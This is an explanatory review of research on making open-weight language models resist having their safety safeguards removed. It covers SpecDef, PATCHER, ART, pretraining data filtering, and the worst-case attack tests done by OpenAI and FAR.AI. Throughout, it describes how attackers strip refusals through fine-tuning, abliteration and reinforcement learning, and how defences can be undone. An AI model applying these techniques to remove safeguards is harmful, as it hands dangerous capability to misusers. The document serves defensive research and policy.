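The method is easier to follow with single numbers in place of matrices. A layer that multiplies its input by 2 is replaced by two layers, the first multiplying by 2,000 and the second by 0.001. If the input is 1 and the loss is (output − target)², the curvature with respect to the original weight is 2, so training is stable with step sizes below 1. The curvature with respect to the new 0.001 weight is 2 × 2,000², or 8 million, so training diverges with any step size above 0.00000025. If an attacker shrinks the steps that far, most of the network's other weights hardly move.

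Applying SpecDef takes seconds because it requires no training. Rosati's team used it on a version of Llama 3.1 8B already unlearned with ELM, changing the 25 largest singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers. Without SpecDef, fine-tuning restored WMDP biology accuracy to above 60% in 26 to 120 steps on average. With α at 10,000, every run at all five strengths diverged, which the team defined as a doubling of perplexity, within about 10 to 15 steps on average, and accuracy stayed near 20%. SpecDef hardly changed the model's general abilities before the attack. Even with α at a billion, MMLU moved by 0.1 points.

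The method also worked with LoRA on GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open-weight model. Optimisers designed to handle steep curvature at most delayed the failure. Even with Muon, the best of them, every run diverged once α reached 100,000.

Setting α too low could help an attacker. In a separate test, the team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on harmful answers until its harmfulness score passed 0.6. Without SpecDef, this took 293 steps at the gentlest attack strength. With α at 1,000, the three runs stopped after 33 steps on average, with a mean score of 0.67. At least one had diverged, but the others had evidently passed 0.6 far faster than before. With α at a million, all the runs diverged with scores below 0.05. Larger gradients speed up training but make it diverge if they are too large.

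SpecDef also slows training on any data, harmful or not, so a hospital or university couldn't fine-tune the model either, and adapting a model is one of the main reasons to want its weights. TAR at least allowed fine-tuning on economics.

### Why an informed attacker can undo it

Rosati and colleagues don't claim that SpecDef is secure. The extra layers are visible in the published model, and the team acknowledges that an attacker who recognises them can merge them back together. A developer might disguise the change, but the researchers argue that this wouldn't help for long because of a limit on the whole approach.

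They first show that a developer who wants to raise the curvature without bound and leave the model's outputs unchanged has to do it through the weight matrices. This result mainly assumes that the data are bounded and that the network's activation functions don't magnify differences between inputs. They then show that an attacker can reduce the largest singular value to its k-th root by training a model k times larger.

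A model twice the size brings a singular value of 10,000 down to 100, and one four times the size brings it down to 10. The defender can raise α freely, but each increase in k cuts the benefit drastically. For an 8B model, k = 4 means training a 32B-sized model for perhaps a few hundred steps, which a well-funded attacker could afford. But the attacker would need to understand the defence, so it may still stop people who only know how to run a standard fine-tuning script.

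The paper concludes that lasting protection needs something other than slower convergence. Its theorem concerns defences that keep the model's outputs the same and change how it trains, so it does not cover methods that destroy information, such as distillation into a fresh network.

### Longer simulated attacks

TAR's developers limited the simulated attacks in training to 64 steps because each update to the model needed a new simulation. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, a procedure that needs less compute because it reuses each simulated attack many times. It protects refusals but isn't designed to remove hazardous knowledge.

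PATCHER fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful answers for 300 steps and records the total change in the weights as an attack vector, δ. For the next 1,000 steps, it trains the real model on refusals with the loss

α · L_safe(θ + δ) + (1 − α) · L_safe(θ)

so the model learns to refuse both as it is and with the attack vector added. (α is 0.5 here and has nothing to do with SpecDef's multiplier.) Then it computes a new δ, and so on for 15 rounds. The whole run takes 4,500 steps of simulated attack, where TAR's biosecurity training took 48,000.

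The saving depends on the attack vector staying roughly accurate as the model changes. The one-weight example used for TAR shows how it becomes inaccurate. The attacker wants to move the weight to 4, and two steps take it from 1 to 2.08, so the attack vector δ is 1.08. The defender wants the attacked weight near zero and takes two steps using this δ, which brings the original weight down to about 0.25. An attack from there ends at 1.60, not the 1.33 that δ predicts, because the attacker's steps are larger when the weight starts further from 4.

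PATCHER's developers derive a limit on the error in the defender's gradient, relative to the true gradient:

error ≤ η · [ M₋ · T_test + M₊ · G · (T_test − T_train) ] + smaller terms

Here η is the step size, T_train and T_test are the lengths of the simulated and real attacks, M₋ and M₊ limit the curvature of the harmful and safe losses, and G compares the sizes of their gradients. Reusing δ affects only the smaller terms. Longer simulations shrink the second part, which is why PATCHER uses them. The first part remains even when the two lengths match, and it grows with the length of the real attack. Once the error exceeds 1, the theory no longer guarantees that a defence step helps.

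The experiments partly support the theory. Simulated attacks of 50 steps gave little protection. Protection improved quickly as the attacks lengthened to 300 steps, then levelled off. Using each attack vector for 500 steps worked about as well as using it for 200, but using it for 1,000 was somewhat worse.

Most tests used the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B. The standard attack was 2,000 steps of full fine-tuning on 200 harmful examples mixed with 800 maths problems. The paper also reports this attack on Llama 3 8B, starting from the base model with basic instruction training. With ordinary refusal training, that model gave fully harmful answers after the attack to 91% of requests in AdvBench, 48% in BeaverTails and 91% in HEx-PHI, three sets of harmful requests. With PATCHER, the figures were 56%, 26% and 56%. This is a substantial reduction, but the model still complied with more than half of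 the requests in two of the three sets, so its refusals alone hardly make it safe to release.

The results look weaker when other models do the grading. The main figures use Qwen3-Max as the grader. The developers also had four other models grade the Qwen2.5-1.5B results, and the table gives the average share of harmful answers across the three sets of requests.

| Grading model | Ordinary refusal training | PATCHER |
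|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 51.1% | 20.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.6% | 16.9% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 21.4% | 15.7% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 13.5% | 10.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 15.5% | 11.5% |

PATCHER wins with every grader, as its developers say, but changing the grader cuts its lead from 30 points to between three and six. The developers also had a student label 650 answers by hand. The student marked 137 as harmful and Qwen3-Max marked 139, so Qwen3-Max's totals look sensible and the other graders may be too strict. Still, the abstract's claim that PATCHER cuts the success rate by 53% to 68% in relative terms depends heavily on the choice of grader.

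The developers tried to break their own defence. When the attacker used the DPO loss to train the model to prefer harmful answers to refusals, PATCHER did about as well as ordinary refusal training, with harmful-answer rates of 42% to 45% against 41% to 47%. PATCHER's rate rose to 64% with a different step size and reached 63% under one of the LoRA attacks, compared with 80% and 74% for ordinary refusal training. The developers suggest adding more varied attackers to the simulation, as the TAR team did after its early failures.

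### Training against attacks that involve no training

Kuo and colleagues found that SEAM and TAR, two defences aimed at fine-tuning, also failed against methods that need no training.

Their proposed remedy is abliteration-resistant tuning, or ART. "Abliteration" is a name for removing the internal direction that largely controls a model's refusals. ART simulates the removal during training, as TAR simulates fine-tuning. In each round, it tries the removal at every layer and keeps the version θ̃ that makes harmful answers most likely. It then updates the original weights θ to minimise

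−γ₁ · log L_harmful(θ̃) + γ₂ · L_refusal(θ)

The first term makes harmful answers unlikely even after the removal, and the second preserves refusals in the model as released. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set the balance between them. ART uses the same first-order shortcut for the gradient as TAR, but its simulated attack needs much less compute because it takes no gradient steps.

On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ART lowered the success rate of removing the refusal direction from 99% to 65% on BeaverTails. It did nothing against fine-tuning, which succeeded about 77% of the time with or without it. Adding ART to TAR made both attacks less successful, lowering the rate from 83% to 67% for removing the refusal direction and from 50% to 43% for fine-tuning. On Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, ART lowered the success rate of removing the refusal direction from 93% to 49%, but the model also began to refuse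 11% of harmless requests, up from none.

Kuo and colleagues present ART as a first attempt, and their own results give reason to be cautious about the size of its benefit. Removing the refusal direction from a TAR version of the same Llama model succeeded on 26% of BeaverTails requests in their main experiments, but on 83% in the ART experiments when TAR was used alone. The difference in set-up changed the result by 57 points, far more than the 16 points ART gained.

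## Does leaving the knowledge out of pretraining work better?

In the main experiment comparing the two, leaving hazardous text out of pre-training protected models against fine-tuning better than adding safeguards afterwards. But it doesn't stop a model from using hazardous text in the prompt, and it can't protect a model that already exists.

Every Llama 3 safeguard described so far starts from weights that already hold the knowledge. Outside researchers can't undo Meta's pretraining, so they can only suppress the knowledge, and attackers have usually managed to recover it. A model whose training texts contained no information about the facts would automatically meet Deeb and Roger's definition of removal, because its weights couldn't depend on those facts.

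O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained such models from scratch for *Deep Ignorance*. The team came from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. Casper had earlier worked on Che's comparison of eight unlearning methods. The team writes in EleutherAI's blog post on the paper that suppression after training is plausible only where people use a model through interfaces the developer monitors.

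### Filtering half a trillion tokens

The filter has three steps:

1. Llama 3.3 70B extracts technical terms from papers in WMDP's biology forget set and checks that each is relevant to biological risk. This produced a blocklist of 6,178 terms.
2. A program searches every training document for these terms and keeps any document with fewer than two of them.
3. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, reads the rest. It removes a document if any part scores above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1, so even a slight suspicion is enough.

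O'Brien's team trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion were an "annealing" stage with more scientific and instructional text. The strong filter removes everything the blocklist flags, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage (about 35 million) and 9.36% in annealing. The weak filter does the same in the main stage but uses the classifier in annealing, where it removed 4.96%. The team repeated a little text in the filtered models' training data to reach the same 550 billion tokens.

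Filtering added only 0.83% to the training computation, even with the classifier running in both stages. The main expense is the new pre-training run. The team did its runs under a computing contract worth $476,000, and Llama 3 8B trained on about 27 times as much text as one of these models.

The blocklist caught 98% of the hazardous documents in a held-out test, but only 44% to 58% of what it flagged was hazardous, depending on the test set. Its terms include "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine", so it must have removed a lot of ordinary medical text too.

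### Scores before any attack

Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so O'Brien and colleagues removed 405 questions that three other models could all answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also ran a "cloze" test, in which the model is given one option at a time. The option to which it assigns the highest probability, adjusted for length, counts as its answer. Guessing scores 25% on both tests.

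| Model | WMDP biology, all questions | Without shortcut questions | Cloze | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 43.2% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 33.9% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 34.7% | 24.4% | 43.2% |

The filters brought the cloze score down to about chance, but on the multiple-choice questions without shortcuts they removed only about half of the accuracy above chance. The remaining accuracy could come from knowledge that got past the filters or from subtler shortcuts for choosing between options. Unfamiliarity with the format probably doesn't explain these results, because extra training on 98,764 multiple-choice documents raised the filtered and unfiltered models' scores by the same two points.

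General ability hardly changed. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points and the average of four general tests by about half a point, while that average rose slightly with the weak filter. By comparison, TAR lowered Llama 3's MMLU score by more than ten points.

Because of the longest-answer trick, the earlier Llama 3 models that scored in the low forties after an attack may not have recovered much hazardous knowledge. Such shortcuts are much less likely to explain the many recoveries to 60% or 70%.

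### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

In the main attack, the team fine-tuned each model for up to 10,000 steps on about 305 million tokens from WMDP's biology forget set. That set includes the papers the benchmark's questions were based on, so the attack in effect taught the model the answers. The team ran the attack four times per model, twice with full fine-tuning and twice with LoRA. They also attacked copies of the unfiltered model protected by circuit breakers (the RR method), with and without latent adversarial training.

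The filtered models resisted fine-tuning best, and O'Brien's team reports that they outperformed the post-training safeguards by more than a factor of ten. But the paper shows the scores during these attacks only as curves and doesn't define the accuracy at which a defence counts as broken, so ten thousand steps is the length of the test, not a measured breaking point. Each curve also averages four runs, which can hide an attacker's best result.

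The difference was clearer with harmless data. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid the circuit breakers but left the filtered models' WMDP scores unchanged. One would expect this if the circuit breakers had hidden the knowledge and filtering had kept most of it out.

An attacker might try to restore the missing knowledge by training the model on the documents the filter removed. For the conference version of their paper, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tested this by retraining the weakly filtered model on the 80,000 annealing documents that the classifier rated most hazardous. They found that this restored less knowledge than training on the same amount of text from the WMDP papers, especially as measured by the cloze test, but they expect the gap to narrow if an attacker has everything the filter removed.

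The attack was still small in absolute terms, taking about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors and using about 1/1,800 as much text as pre-training. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 training steps can probably run thousands more. They think good data will be harder to get than computing power, noting that WMDP cost more than $200,000 to make. That cost would deter casual attackers, but not a well-funded group willing to share the result.

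In the University of Oxford's announcement, Casper said the model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The paper supports a weaker claim. It describes these safeguards as useful but breakable and warns that other attacks might well extract more.

### When the missing text is in the prompt

A filtered model can still use information left out of its training data if that information appears in the prompt. To test this, the team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of papers in the forget set. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. A search tool could supply such text automatically.

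Circuit breakers helped here because they disrupt the processing of hazardous text wherever it comes from. Filtered models with circuit breakers resisted answering even when the prompt contained the abstract. They were also more robust than models that were only filtered when the prompt contained 16 example questions with answers, and when the attacker perturbed their activations. But fine-tuning followed by a prompt containing the abstract defeated every combination.

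The paper replies that if a model can find the text with a search tool, a person can find it without the model. That is fair for looking up single facts. But a model might still help a novice understand and combine the search results, and these questions don't test for that.

The team also tried adding false information to the annealing text, on the theory that a model trained on errors would be harder to teach the correct facts. Claude rewrote the hazardous papers with either subtle or blatant errors. Training on these versions slowed relearning slightly on the multiple-choice test, but more often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that even false biology made the models better at guessing.

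Filtering also seems to do little for refusals. O'Brien and colleagues tested 1.7-billion-weight models from another group, which had filtered toxic and harmful text out of its training data. The filtered model was only slightly harder to fine-tune to comply with harmful requests, and it was much easier to sway with examples in the prompt. They suggest that precise scientific facts come from a few documents, whereas a willingness to comply doesn't depend on any particular fact. Filtering may therefore replace unlearning, but not refusal training.

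### Missed documents and larger models

A larger model can learn more from each document, so it is hard to predict how well filtering will work at scale. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing medical knowledge token by token, instead of by whole documents, became more effective as the models grew. The largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, did as badly on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation.

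In models of up to 521 million weights, even a small increase in the rate of labelling errors made filtering much less effective. The paper recommends filtering aggressively, even though this also removes much harmless text, because a large enough model can learn the harmless subjects from what remains. But such a model could also learn hazardous facts from the few documents the filter misses.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists this as an open question. Two others in the paper are whether a model could infer dangerous knowledge from individually harmless documents, and whether filtering can work for closely entangled skills, such as attacking and defending computer systems.

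*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) proposes selective gradient masking, a method meant to reduce the effect of labelling errors. It reserves some of the model's weights for the hazardous subject during training, so that the developer can remove them afterwards. In a test on Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove, the method balanced forgetting biology and keeping other knowledge better than two data filters did. One filter removed only articles classed as biology, and the other also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science.

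### Slow relearning and missing knowledge

The strongest challenge to *Deep Ignorance* concerns what its attacks measured. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) accepts that complete filtering leaves no information about the excluded texts in the weights, provided the remaining texts are independent of them. But it proves that this lack of information does not limit how fast the model can later learn those texts.

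The paper then tests the published *Deep Ignorance* models. It changes the query and key weights, which a model multiplies together to calculate how strongly one token attends to another. As with spectral deformation, the model gives the same answers but trains differently. For example, if a query weight of 2 and a key weight of 3 are changed to 20 and 0.3, their product is still 6. But the gradient for the query weight falls from 3 to 0.3, and the gradient for the key weight rises from 2 to 20.

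After a change of this general kind, the unfiltered model recovered more slowly than a filtered one, although it had been trained on all the hazardous text. Slow recovery therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge, but the result doesn't show that the filtered models had it. The attacks lasted only 293 steps, and the paper limits its conclusion to those runs.

*DETER* (2026) notes that a model can learn about a subject even after careful data selection, so it suppresses that learning during pre-training. It reports that this made the subject substantially harder to learn by later fine-tuning than filtering alone did, with limited damage to other abilities. Like filtering, the method can't be applied to a model that has already been pre-trained.

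### How far the comparison with Llama 3 goes

*Deep Ignorance* compares filtered models with circuit-breaker models fairly, using the same architecture, amount of training and attacks for both. But the team used its own versions of the circuit breakers and didn't test TAR, which it considered too expensive and delicate.

Comparing these results with the Llama 3 defences is much less reliable because the models differ. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scores 64.6% on the questions without shortcuts and 46.3% on the cloze test, while O'Brien's unfiltered model scores 43.2% and 36.3%, so the filters had far less knowledge to keep out. The smaller training run may also have made O'Brien's models slower to learn from the attacker's papers, and none of them had the chat training that Llama-3-8B-Instruct received.

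The attack data are more similar, since many attacks on Llama 3 also used WMDP's biology papers. The training budgets differ by less than the step counts suggest. Qi's group trained for up to 1,000 steps with up to 64 examples per step, or up to 64,000 examples counting repeats. O'Brien's team trained for 10,000 steps with 16 examples per step, or 160,000 examples, which is two and a half times as many, though the examples may differ in length. A clearer difference is that unlearned Llama models often failed within 100 steps of training on data that didn't contain the answers.

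Developers have shown interest in filtering but have published little about using it. O'Brien and colleagues cite statements by Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic that mention filtering harmful content from pretraining data, and say that none explains precisely what the company removed or how well the filtering worked. Anthropic has also described an experiment in which it trained pairs of models from scratch, with and without text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The experiment shows that Anthropic takes the method seriously, but not that any released model was trained this way.

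## What do these results mean for decisions to release weights?

A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights should assume that a determined attacker will remove the safeguards. The tests on Llama 3 support that assumption, but people disagree about what follows from it. Some conclude that safeguards in the weights can't be relied on at all, so the developer should judge the model as if it had none. Others think a removable safeguard is still worth having, because it makes misuse harder and because many users would lose it only by accident.

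*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) takes the stricter view and treats testing under adversarial fine-tuning as necessary before an open release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, by Stephen Casper and 21 colleagues, supports the more hopeful view. Those colleagues include Peter Henderson, who helped re-test TAR, and Dan Hendrycks, who helped create WMDP. The group accepts that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so a defender can only hope to make removing it laborious. But they think several imperfect measures together could reduce risk substantially.

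### What it costs to remove a safeguard

Casper's group finds that defences do much worse in other people's tests than their developers report. Developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, but in tests by others, the best methods have withstood only several hundred steps.

Part of that gap may arise because one figure counts training steps and the other counts examples. Qi's group trained on up to 64 examples per step. At that rate, 300 steps use 19,200 examples, so both figures could describe the same attack. However, TAR's first paper claimed resistance to thousands of steps, and outside tests contradicted it. "Several hundred" is also too high for most of the attacks on Llama 3 by Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, which broke a TAR model in far fewer steps.

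Even needing thousands of steps might not deter an attacker. Casper's group estimates that such an attack may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. The filtered *Deep Ignorance* models had the strongest protection of any described so far, and the longest attack on them took about 17 hours on two processors. At a rental price of, say, $4 an hour per processor, that would cost about $136.

A larger model costs more to attack. If each step costs 50 times as much on a 405B model as on an 8B one and the number of steps stays the same, a $30 attack would cost $1,500. That would deter someone merely curious, but a group seriously trying to make a weapon will have much larger expenses. The number of steps may also change with model size, and nobody has measured how it changes for a defended model as large as 405B.

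The main weakness of the cost argument is also that only one person has to pay, because others can download the modified model. Thousands of text models fine-tuned to disable their safeguards are already available for download, according to Casper's group. If one person spends $1,500 and a thousand others download the result, the average cost is about $1.50 each. The argument works better for attackers who have a reason not to share, such as a group that wants to keep its interest in pathogens secret, but the price is also least likely to stop such groups.

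O'Brien's team expects good training data to be harder to get than computing time, but Casper's group says it is unclear how much of an obstacle this is. The need for good data hardly protected the unlearned Llama 3 models, since harmless text often restored the knowledge. It is more plausibly an obstacle for filtered models.

### Losing a safeguard by accident

The case for safeguards is stronger when the concern is accidental removal. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own harmless data may weaken the refusals without noticing. If it then publishes the new version or offers it to customers, people with bad intentions get a compliant model without having to remove the safeguards themselves. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a separate threat and provides harmless training sets of 50 and 1,000 examples for testing it.

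Accidents are easier to defend against than deliberate attacks, for two reasons. Ordinary users don't search through dozens of training settings for one that breaks the safeguard, so a defence that survives most fine-tuning runs would prevent most accidents. Ordinary users will also cooperate, and they can test the model again after fine-tuning, add refusals to their training data, or run a filter such as Llama Guard on the model's answers.

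A company worried about accidents has reason to cooperate, and it could get much of the benefit of a tamper-resistant defence from a filter and a second round of testing. A defence meant to prevent accidents therefore has to leave the model's abilities almost intact. The model defended with TAR lost most of its ability to solve school maths problems. RR and Triplet preserve more ability, but their published tests mostly concern deliberate attacks.

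### What developers have tested

Few developers have reported trying to remove their own safeguards before release. Che and colleagues noted that the red-teaming Meta reported for Llama 2 and Llama 3 included no tampering. Dombrowski and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, Meta evaluated its Llama models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks without first trying to remove the safeguards. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) cite the Llama 3 paper as an example of a release that estimated harm from how often the model refused unsafe prompts. They object that such tests cover only the released version, which attackers can modify.

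Other developers have reported no more than Meta has. Casper's group examined the technical reports for ten widely downloaded model families, each from a different organisation and released between January and October 2025.

| Safety measure | Model families whose reports mention it |
|---|---|
| Choosing or filtering training data for safety | 6 of 10 |
| Training for tamper resistance | 0 of 10 |
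| Testing under tampering | 1 of 10 (OpenAI's gpt-oss) |
| Releasing in stages | 0 of 10 |
| Tracing copies and descendants of the model | 0 of 10 |

The group points out that a developer may have done things it didn't report. Some of the six mentions of data are only a sentence or two long, and some concern safety training after pre-training, the kind that fine-tuning removes most easily. Still, a developer with strong evidence of tamper resistance would have strong reason to publish it.

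### OpenAI's attack on its own model

OpenAI, the exception in that table, attacked gpt-oss-120b before releasing its weights in August 2025. OpenAI's Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker couldn't build such a model from scratch but could do a lot of further training. That budget is more than 7,000 times the $136 worked out above, so OpenAI was preparing for a far stronger attacker than the one in the academic tests of Llama 3.

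The team used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training rewards the successful attempts. The team first rewarded answers that complied with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and with mild tuning the model kept its general abilities. The team then tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, it trained the model on specialist questions and on using a web browser. For cybersecurity, it used 264 competition-style hacking exercises.

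The biology training worked better. Scores rose on many tests, partly because the model had stopped refusing and partly because it had become more capable. But the model did worse than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, on all but one of the company's own biology tests, where it scored one point higher. In outside tests run with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1, a rival open-weight model, with browsing.

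Removing refusals made little difference in the hacking exercises because the original model had never refused them. Most of its failures came from general problems such as poor use of time and tools. On simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a whole operation, every model scored zero unless it had hints.

OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities available in open models but would not advance the frontier much, and this contributed to its decision to publish the weights. Its argument does not depend on the model's refusals surviving tampering, so the company in effect followed the stricter reading.

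OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. By the time of the comparison with o3, however, the company was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. A score similar to o3's on the outside tests therefore puts the attacked model below the High level but doesn't show how far below.

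Wallace and colleagues may also have underestimated the worst case. They acknowledge that their training dataset was fairly small and that an attacker might gain more by adding back documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pre-training. But they did not give the rival open models the same training, which makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it probably was.

OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training data, but the model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had no such reduction. This suggests that halving the data isn't enough. It doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, whose filters were meant to remove nearly every relevant document.

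### Marginal risk

OpenAI's argument relies partly on marginal risk, which is the danger a release adds to what people can already download. If an equally capable model is already available, one more gives attackers little. This is reasonable for a single decision, but small increases can add up over a series of releases. Suppose each developer releases a model that scores three points higher on some hazardous ability than the best one available. Each can truthfully call its contribution small, but after ten releases the best open model is 30 points better. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend considering absolute risk too.

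If a model is harmless enough even after a worst-case attack, its developer can release it whether or not its safeguards work. If the attacked model is too dangerous, release would be acceptable only with a safeguard that attackers can't remove, and no defence tested on Llama 3 comes close. So tamper resistance matters most for the dangerous models, on which current methods can't be trusted. OpenAI's team thinks even small open models may reach the High level if progress continues at a similar pace, and names methods like TAR among the approaches that developers may then need.

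### Measuring the safety gap in Llama 3

Dombrowski and colleagues, at the research organisation FAR.AI, wanted a cheaper test that any developer could run. Their toolkit removes a model's refusals and compares its dangerous abilities before and after, using

effective dangerous capability = accuracy on WMDP × compliance rate

The compliance rate is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers, as judged by StrongREJECT's grader. For biology, the team used 283 requests written by another language model. The safety gap is the increase in effective dangerous capability once the refusals are gone.

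Three methods removed the models' refusals: fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples, fine-tuning on harmless datasets, and deleting the activation direction that controls refusal. The tests covered five Llama 3 models, from the 1B version to the 405B. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, and the altered ones with up to 95%. The alterations hardly changed accuracy on WMDP biology, which ranged from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest.

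Suppose an attack raises compliance from 5% to 95% in both the 1B and 405B models. The 1B model's score rises from 0.55 × 0.05 ≈ 0.03 to 0.55 × 0.95 ≈ 0.52, an increase of about 0.49. The 405B model's score rises from 0.04 to 0.81, an increase of 0.77. The two models look almost equally safe before the attack, so a developer who tested only the released versions would miss nearly all of the difference between them.

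The measure probably understates that difference. A model with no relevant knowledge that always complied would still score 0.25 by guessing. If accuracy is rescaled so that guessing counts as zero, the 1B model has 40% of the available knowledge and the 405B model has 80%. The gaps become 0.36 and 0.72, so the larger model's gap is twice the smaller one's instead of about one and a half times.

If refusals can be removed at every size, a wider gap in larger models is close to inevitable, because larger models contain more knowledge. The successful removal of refusals at 405B is the more useful finding. The toolkit couldn't handle a model that big on the team's eight processors, so the researchers wrote separate code to fine-tune a version with compressed weights. Fine-tuning lowered the quality of answers to harmless questions by 10 to 30 points, with smaller losses in larger models. Deleting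 the refusal direction caused almost no loss in the models tested, but the team couldn't test it on the 405B.

These results concern Meta's ordinary refusal training, so they don't show how an unlearned or TAR-trained 405B model would behave. The score is also the product of results from two separate tests, one of willingness and one of knowledge. Dombrowski and colleagues note that it may be too high if models are worse at answering truly dangerous questions than the harmless ones in WMDP.

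### An open release in 2026

Meta released another family of open-weight models, Muse Glimmer, on August 10, 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that they are small enough to run on a laptop. In its description of the 30B model, reproduced on the page for Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, Meta mentions no attempt to retrain the model for harmful purposes. Meta rated the model's chemical and biological risk as "moderate or lower" after testing. It inferred the same rating for cybersecurity and loss of control because the model is generally weaker than the closed Muse Spark, which had received that rating.

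Meta's reasoning resembles OpenAI's. Muse Glimmer did about as well as other open models of its size on biology and chemistry tests, and worse than the larger open model Kimi K3, so Meta considered it unlikely to enable new threats. But OpenAI had deliberately trained a version of its model to be dangerous and used that version in its comparison. Meta also tested common uses with filters on the prompts and answers. Developers can learn from those tests how a well-built product would behave, but they can learn little about what someone could do with the weights without those filters.

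Meta may have covered part of the gap in another way. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks, states that its assessments typically use a version of a frontier model from before the safety measures were added. Testing that version takes little effort and shows what an attacker gets by removing refusals. It doesn't show what abilities the attacker could add with more training, and added ability accounted for some of the improvement in OpenAI's biology tests. Meta also doesn't class Muse Glimmer as a frontier model, so the framework's requirements may not have applied to it.

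A developer who uses unlearning to remove biology knowledge after pre-training can test the checkpoint from before the unlearning. But if the developer instead filters the pre-training data, no earlier checkpoint contains that knowledge, and they have to estimate the worst case by training the model on the filtered material.

Muse Spark 1.2 is a more demanding case. It is a more powerful model, and Meta promised to open its weights within weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Under its framework, Meta should update the risk report when a model moves from closed to open release. The change matters partly because Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* includes a section on the security of the weights, and that protection ends when the company publishes them.

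### What guidance asks for

Advice to developers consistently recommends tampering tests but sets no common standard for them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for analysing the harm an open model could do after malicious fine-tuning, but describes estimating worst-case behaviour under realistic tampering as an unsolved problem. Casper's group also finds no established procedure, and worries that developers could use superficial safeguards to pass weak tests.

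The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration has been cautious about safeguards built into a model's weights. *Public Safety*, part of its report on open-weight models, suggests that weakening a model before release, so that it is less able to produce dangerous information, may work. It adds that how well different safeguards work is poorly understood, and that closed models may end up with significantly more protection. The Llama 3 tests have filled some of that gap, and their results mostly count against open models.

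Some policy advice still relies on the original claims. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) lists TAR as a promising way to add layers that resist removal, although it says such methods are at an early stage. Qi and colleagues had published their re-tests more than a year before. TAR also changes the model's existing weights rather than adding protective layers. A regulator who asked developers to use TAR could get damaged models that attackers can still repair.

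Guidance would be more useful if it named the attacks a model must survive rather than a defence. It could require a developer to state the kinds of attack tested, their budgets and the worst result, much as in the proposal to rate safeguards like safes. It could also require someone other than the developer to repeat the tests. Outsiders have made almost every serious correction in this field, and several of the mistakes were too small for a reader of the original paper to notice.

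### What open Llama 3 weights contributed

Open weights made those corrections possible. Qi's group published its re-tests four months after the TAR paper, and Schwinn bypassed the safeguards in the circuit-breaker models within about a month. Both tested the checkpoints the defenders had published, so errors in reproducing the models could not explain the failures.

Many groups used the same model, which made their results easier to compare. Che's comparison of eight unlearning methods would have been much less informative if each method had started from a different model. But any popular model of moderate size would have worked. Łucki and colleagues ran their most revealing tests on Zephyr-7B, the RepNoise tests used Llama 2, and O'Brien's team trained its own models. If Meta had never released Llama 3, researchers would probably have reached the same main conclusions on Mistral or Qwen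 models, perhaps a little later.

Larger open models are useful for other safety research. Casper's group credits the release of DeepSeek R1 with allowing independent work on a model near the frontier. Some questions about tampering also require large models, especially whether defences get stronger or weaker with size. But a developer can let researchers study a large model without giving it to everyone. It can share the weights with a small group first, or let users fine-tune the model on its own servers and watch what they try. The drawback of these arrangements is that the developer decides who may criticise its model, but they also let it stop if the results are bad.

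### The case of the 405B model

The research on Llama 3 does little to support the argument that Meta had to release its 405B model for safety research. Very little of the work used that model, and a few outside researchers with access to the weights could have produced the toolkit's result. That result is also a reason for caution, because the 405B model had the most knowledge of hazardous biology of the five models tested, and its refusals were also removed.

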